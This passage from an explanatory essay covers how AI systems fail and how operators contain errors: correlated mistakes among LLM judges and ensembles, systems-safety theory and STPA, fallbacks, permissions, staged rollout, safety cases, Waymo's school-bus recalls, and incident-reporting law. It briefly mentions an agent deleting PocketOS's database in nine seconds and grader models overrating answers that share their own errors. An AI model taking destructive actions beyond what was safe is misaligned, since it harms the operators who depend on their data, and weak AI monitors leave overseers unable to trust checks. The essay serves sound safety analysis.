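Developers often have one language model check another's answers, or have several models vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar the models' mistakes are. One leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average; random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure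 was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Those percentages measure how misleading agreement can be when two models are both wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they can't replace the "half" in the 1-in-200 example. When one model grades another, it will mark a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that grading models gave too high a rating to models less accurate than themselves.

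Later studies measured how often the models' errors coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and had them judge whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts such a figure into an equivalent number of independent votes:

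n_eff = n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

For nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those, so a unanimous verdict was right only 91% of the time. The vote scored 72.0% overall, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree on, and disagreeing with the majority on those isn't always a mistake. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained little of the shortfall.

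Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were 91 to 93% accurate, with an average error correlation of 0.56. If two models each err on 8% of cases, that correlation means both are wrong on nearly 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. When one errs, the other also errs about 60% of the time, so assuming that one model repeats half of another's errors is not pessimistic for models like these.

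Mistakes in the benchmark could explain some of this. If a reference answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the reference answers and found that the correlation among ten weaker judges barely changed, but a few wrong reference answers matter more for models that make few errors. The sample was also small, at 400 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.42 to 0.68.

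Using a variety of models helps, within limits. The errors of strong and weak models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the equivalent number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. Weak models can outvote better ones even when their errors are independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a vote among 15 models, which scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one without an answer key.

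### Can anyone test the systems view?

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley challenged Perrow's pessimism in the 1980s. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power, and found complex, tightly coupled organisations with remarkably few serious accidents. Their explanation, which became known as high-reliability theory, was that these organisations trained constantly, had backup for important tasks and were willing to let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous incidents, some of them partly caused by safety devices, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better.

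Neither side can easily prove the other wrong. Perrow called accidents in such systems inevitable but gave no rate, so a long safe record doesn't refute him. He also gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. The Tempe crash can't settle the matter either, because Uber's test programme had few of the habits the Berkeley group described, and both theories would have predicted trouble.

Critics also complain that systems explanations spread the blame until nobody is responsible. This is a real danger when an investigation stops at "culture" as the cause. STPA is less vulnerable to this criticism because it links every unsafe action to a named controller, and Rismani and colleagues count traceable accountability among its benefits. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, but it addressed its recommendations to particular bodies, including Uber, the state of Arizona and the federal road-safety regulator.

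The objection about testing is harder to answer. After an accident, an analyst can always find some inadequate control, so an explanation in STAMP's terms is almost impossible to disprove. Kroll and colleagues' argument has a related weakness. They identify warning signs in past disasters, such as permanent rush, weak internal controls and a "no bad news" culture, and say these are common in the information technology sector. If so, most organisations with these signs don't have a disaster, so the signs alone can't identify the ones that will.

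Researchers also dispute whether STAMP transfers to AI. Kroll and colleagues think it does, and reject the idea that AI is so new that safety methods have to start from scratch. Rismani and colleagues broadly agree, but note that people disagree about which outputs of an AI system are harmful, whereas everyone accepts that a plane crash is a loss. Even the first step of STPA can therefore be contentious. Opaque models complicate the later steps. An engineer can read the 80 stored in a tracker, but nobody could have found the assumption that the volume belonged to staging by looking inside the coding agent.

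Rismani and colleagues tested the transfer on three systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses without human approval, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met monthly with two of its researchers for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. The basic steps worked for all three systems but needed different degrees of adaptation to each model's opacity, autonomy and range of outputs. The analysis also found hazards that build up from separate small problems during development, which reviews of a single dataset or model tend to miss.

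The study shows that the method can be used on AI systems, though the people who used it had also written the adapted guideline. The study was not designed to measure whether STPA finds more hazards than cheaper methods. Separate teams could test this by analysing the same system with different methods before its release, then comparing their lists of hazards with what goes wrong later.

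## Managing errors that testing did not find

Some errors get past both hazard analysis and testing. Operators can still prepare for errors nobody predicted by limiting the damage they can do, or at least by arranging for someone to learn of them quickly. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Its cars have no driver to correct a mistake, and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes Waymo's recall filings.

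### Limits on where a system may operate

A developer can keep a system out of conditions it handles badly. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. The domain can include restrictions on place, time of day, surroundings and type of road, as NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines it. In terms of Burton's safety contract, an operating limit enforces the assumptions A, so the guarantee has to hold only where those assumptions hold.

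Waymo used such a limit after an incident on 20 April 2026, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes. On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, an empty car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo had no quick repair for that decision, but on the same day it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a final remedy.

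A limit like this prevents every error that the excluded conditions would have triggered, including errors nobody knows about, and it can take effect within hours. It doesn't prevent errors in conditions that nobody has linked to a failure. It also requires the company to predict the flood before the car reaches it. The April limits were apparently too narrow. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

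The errors can also return when the limit ends. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, so the company paused freeway rides in four metropolitan areas and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that it started freeway driving again in July. Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of its cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. The pause prevented these errors while it lasted, but driverless cars that stay off freeways meet no freeway construction zones, so a pause also removes the best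 evidence of whether a fix works.

### A simple component that takes over

Engineers can pair a learned component with a much simpler one that they can verify, and add a switch between the two. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this design, often called the simplex architecture. The learned component runs the system most of the time. If the system approaches danger, the switch hands control to the simple component early enough for that component to avoid it.

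For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple component could be a full stop, and the switch would act when

d ≤ v·t + v² / (2b)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the braking rate. For a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a half-second delay and a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is 6.9 + 16.1, or 23 metres. Engineers can check this rule with ordinary methods because it is one formula with four inputs.

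The switch catches any planning error that sends the car towards an obstacle, whatever caused it. In Tempe, such a rule would not have had to settle whether the woman was a vehicle or a bicycle, though it would still have had to judge whether she would enter the car's path. Volvo's simulations of its factory braking are fairly good evidence for the idea. Braking also limits harm when it comes too late to prevent a collision. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and she had minor injuries. Waymo's statement, which Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes, puts the car's speed at about 17 mph before it braked and under 6 mph at contact. That removes almost nine-tenths of the energy of the impact. (The braking was part of Waymo's main system and not a separate fallback.)

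A fallback misses dangers that don't affect the quantities it measures. For example, if a car's sign reader misreads a 30 limit as an 80, a rule that brakes for obstacles within 23 metres won't slow the car until something enters that range, such as a child stepping into the road.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze at dead traffic lights and blocked other vehicles during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. A whole fleet stopping for the same reason is worse than one stopped car, because it could hold up an ambulance. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to be a simpler way of flying.

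### Second checks that fail differently

A second check is useful to the extent that it makes different errors from the first, and developing the two separately doesn't ensure that. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written independently from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because different programmers found the same cases hard.

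Giving the second check different information is more promising. For the sign reader, a map is a better check than another classifier, because glare can't alter the map. The map has its own errors, such as missing roadworks, but these are largely unrelated to glare.

When two checks share a part, the overlap can be hard to spot until both fail. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights for more than four hours after a router that a contractor was replacing flooded the network with traffic. Roda explains in *When nobody checks the work* that the agency's backup communications ran on the same network. Officials did not link the failure to AI, but a learned system with two detectors that rely on one camera has the same weakness.

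Designers also have to decide what happens when the checks disagree. They can require both checks to approve an action before it goes ahead. This makes the dangerous error rarer but needless stops more common, which is usually worthwhile for a car beside a school bus but not for a spam filter.

### Narrow permissions and actions that can be undone

The clearest example of why permissions matter is PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. A permission rule restricts actions, so it works whether or not the model's reasoning is right. A company might let an agent read customer records freely, require a person to approve the refunds it proposes, and give it no credentials for deleting storage. The company can also build in a delay or keep a copy so that someone can reverse the actions the agent does take.

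This catches errors whether they come from an AI system, an employee or an attacker. It does not prevent harm that an agent does with permissions it needs. For example, an airline's agent must be able to change bookings, so it can change the wrong one. A period for undoing an action also helps only if somebody notices the error in time. PocketOS was bound to notice the loss of its live data, but a wrong birth date in a medical record might go unnoticed for years. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending confidential data to a stranger or driving past a school bus's stop arm.

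*75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) cites an IBM report in which 92% of organisations with an AI-related security breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Without the same figure for organisations that had no breach, we can't tell whether controls helped. If 92% of those organisations also lacked them, the figure would be no evidence that controls prevent breaches. The better argument for narrow permissions is that they directly limit what an AI system can do, for example by blocking it from deleting a database.

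### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a developer gives new software to a small share of users or vehicles, compares them with the rest, and widens the release only if nothing gets worse. If something does, the developer rolls back to the old version. Staged releases suit faults that arise from an update, and they limit how many people are exposed before the fault is found.

A staged rollout can miss rare errors because, like any other test, it covers a limited number of cases. Suppose a fleet meets 4,000 school buses a week, and a new fault appears in 1 encounter in 1,000. If 5% of the cars have the new software, they meet 200 buses a week, and the chance that the fault appears in a given week is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. Reaching a 95% chance would take 15 weeks. A summer trial would probably miss the fault, because hardly any school buses are running.

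Somebody also has to recognise the error when it occurs. A software crash shows up in any log, but a silent error shows up only if the developer has thought to count something related to it, such as how often cars pass a school bus with its stop arm out. Rolling back to the old version also brings back the errors that the new one had fixed, and operators who had adapted to the new version have to adapt again.

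### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a main claim and divides it until each part rests on something that a reviewer can inspect. For the sign reader, the main claim might be that speed assistance doesn't make serious accidents more likely on the roads where it operates. Three of the supporting claims could be:

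- The car rarely displays a limit above the real one, which road tests in all seasons support.
- The dashboard signals doubt whenever the map and camera disagree, which software tests support.
- The carmaker learns of a recurring misreading within a month, which a log of outvoted frames supports.

The carmaker in the village example couldn't have supported the last of these, since it kept no such log. Writing or reviewing a safety case reveals problems like this one, where a claim has nothing to support it. A safety case doesn't catch particular errors while the system runs, and it can't include a hazard that nobody imagined. But it does state what each of the other measures is meant to do, so a later incident can count as evidence against a specific claim.

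People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they may look only for supporting evidence. The standard warning is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Reviewers can counter this bias by looking for reasons each claim might be false. There is little controlled evidence on how much safer a system becomes when its makers have to write a safety case.

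### The school buses of Austin

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account.

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. The feature had been harmless around school buses until the new predictions triggered it. In STPA's terms, the car took an unsafe control action because its process model was wrong.

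Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus's arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring detected this, but the company only later identified it as the first known case. The first of 12 related traffic citations dates from three days after that incident. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA meanwhile opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the prompt.

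A rough calculation suggests why testing before release could have missed the fault. Waymo's safety chief has said that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. If the figure is only 2,000, the 12 citations over about seven weeks amount to about one per 1,200 encounters. Testers would need about 3,500 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that rare at least once. The true rate was higher, since not every violation leads to a citation, but a test with a few hundred encounters could still easily have missed the fault.

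On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The company validated the fix and deployed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, during that rollout. Reverting to the pre-August software would presumably have ended this behaviour sooner, but it would also have undone any other improvements made since.

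Waymo could also have limited when its cars drove. The Austin school district in Texas, whose buses have cameras that film passing cars, asked the company to stop driving during the hours when children travel. In an email on 24 November, the regulator asked Waymo whether it had stopped and whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). CBS News reported that Waymo refused the district's request (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, all 3,067 affected cars already had the new software.

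CBS News counted at least four more violations between the update and late January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

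The behaviour was the same as in September, but the cause was different. The November fix stopped cars from putting other traffic's progress ahead of waiting for a bus. In January the car waited correctly until the remote assistant, who served as a second check, gave it wrong information. The car might have stayed where it was if it had needed both its own reading and the assistant's to show that the signals were off.

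There were earlier hints that the fix covered only part of the problem. The district's November letter listed 19 violations in Austin alone, while Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault it had repaired. Paperwork may explain some of the difference, but some of the 19 violations could well have had other causes.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the regulator says most of the incidents happened after the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

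Waymo also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, noting that the Austin district used to record more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. None of Waymo's violations led to a collision. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals can't be compared without knowing how many school buses each group encountered. Even if Waymo is right, a single update can spread a fault to every car in a fleet, while bad habits don't spread that way among human drivers.

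### Does a fallback make robust models unnecessary?

Some researchers think developers can manage without robust models, a claim made in the title of *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023). They argue that adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy and still lets many attacks through, while a narrow permission or a verified brake costs less and works against errors that no attacker or tester has found. They conclude that money spent on the system around the model prevents more harm than money spent on the model.

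The usual reply is that a fallback needs to know when to take over. If e is the share of cases the model gets wrong, r the share of those errors that trigger the fallback and f the share of right answers that trigger it needlessly, then

expected harm per case = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)·f·h

where an uncaught error counts as 1, a needless takeover counts as h, and a takeover after a real error does no harm. Take a model that errs once in 1,000 cases and a trigger that catches 90% of errors and acts needlessly in 1% of other cases. If a needless takeover is a hundredth as harmful as an uncaught error, the fallback cuts the harm from 0.001 to 0.0002. If it is a tenth as harmful, as a sudden stop on a busy road might be, the harm rises to 0.0011, and the system would be slightly safer with no fallback at all.

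The seriousness of this objection depends on what the trigger has to recognise. The braking rule needs a distance and a speed, which sensors can measure without assessing whether the planner is right. The Austin cars had a good fallback, which was to stay where they were, but they could not reliably detect whether the bus's signals were on. Detecting the signals is a recognition task like the ones learned models fail at, so a fallback for this kind of error needs a trigger that can fail in the same way as the model.

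Fixed limits avoid the objection because they have no trigger. A cap on braking, a token confined to web domains and a ban on freeways all apply whether or not the model is right, but they make the system somewhat less useful every day. So the claim in the paper's title is right about harms that a fixed limit or a measurable trigger can prevent. For other harms, the model's own accuracy still matters. A better model also helps every fallback, because it makes fewer errors for the trigger to miss.

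### What incident records leave out

Waymo could find its fault because it owned all the cars and could compare events across them. Most organisations that use AI see only their own few failures, so they depend on other organisations' reports. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for reporting systems like those in medicine and transport, because many risks of general-purpose models depend on context and appear only after release.

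Companies' reports to investors are a poor source of information about AI incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) could link 307 of 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the companies' filings with the securities regulator in the twelve months after each incident. The filings identified only four of the incidents. For three more, they mentioned a legal consequence, such as a regulator's action, but did not describe the incident. For 278, they had only general language about AI risks, which matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 cases. For the remaining 22, they contained nothing related.

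US securities rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so missing disclosures aren't evidence that companies broke the law or hid anything. A school-bus violation, for example, hardly affects the value of Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents. The few cases with real disclosure involved large sums or formal legal proceedings, including about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. The sample leaves out private companies and incidents that never reached the press. Still, engineers who want to learn from other companies' failures would find almost nothing in these documents.

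*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applied an easier standard, checking whether companies' filings covered the type of risk involved in each incident. Even with risks grouped into only seven broad domains, 42% of incidents had no match in the filings. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a sentence about the company's AI in general.

Companies aren't always organised to learn from their own incidents either. BSI, the British standards and certification company, found in October 2026 that three in four businesses had had an AI failure in the past year and that 47% had a formal process for managing AI incidents, according to Mills. A year earlier, the AI Data & Analytics Network reported that BSI had found such a process at 29% of organisations, and that only 32% logged problems with AI tools. That earlier research drew on two polls of more than 850 business leaders, according to BSI's *Firms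 ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025). The rise from 29% to 47% may be real, but different samples or wording could account for some of it. BSI also sells audits and training in this field. A "failure" in a survey can be anything from a bad summary to a serious injury.

Voluntary public databases fill part of the gap but have several weaknesses. The AI Incident Database draws on media reports, so it misses failures that companies dealt with quietly. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that the developers and users of AI systems report too little. A count of incidents also does not show the rate of failure. Mills reports that the database added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, which could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more diligent editors.

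Automatic collection also introduces errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and label news stories. One entry, *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026), came from an opinion poll about company policies and describes no event. Records are also scattered across many organisations. According to slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, there are about 23 bodies in incident reporting and seven that track AI or algorithmic incidents, besides dozens in neighbouring fields such as computer security.

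Aviation has a better system for learning about errors. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report. They therefore have a reason to report mistakes that did no harm, which are far more common than crashes. AI has no equivalent system. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends a mixed framework in which companies must report certain incidents to an independent body. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that by December 2025 several research groups supported a national database.

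### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties, but most of them have not taken effect. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents to the authorities. They will normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but ten if someone has died and two for widespread harm or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The Act leaves cars largely to their own approval rules, so these duties will not apply directly to a sign reader.

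A serious incident under the Act involves actual harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights, so a near miss doesn't count. American rules for driverless cars have a similar gap. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving. Waymo's school bus violations were not crashes, because no car hit anyone while passing a bus. In its letter of December 2025, NHTSA therefore asked for video of incidents "not reportable" under the order as well as those that are. It could demand this because it had opened an investigation after a story in the media. Once a company itself decides that a safety defect exists, it must notify NHTSA, whether or not there has been a crash.

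American law requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adds nonbinding guidance for devices that use AI. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, first finalized in December 2024, lets a manufacturer include planned changes to a model in its original application, with the tests each change must pass and an assessment of its effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends planning how to monitor a device's performance in use, which would help with a fault like the sepsis model's.

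Outside such regulated fields, American companies mostly have voluntary guidance. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) advises organisations to monitor AI systems after deployment, collect reports from users, and prepare to override or shut down a system and recover from incidents. It does not set an error rate at which a company should act or a deadline for telling anyone.
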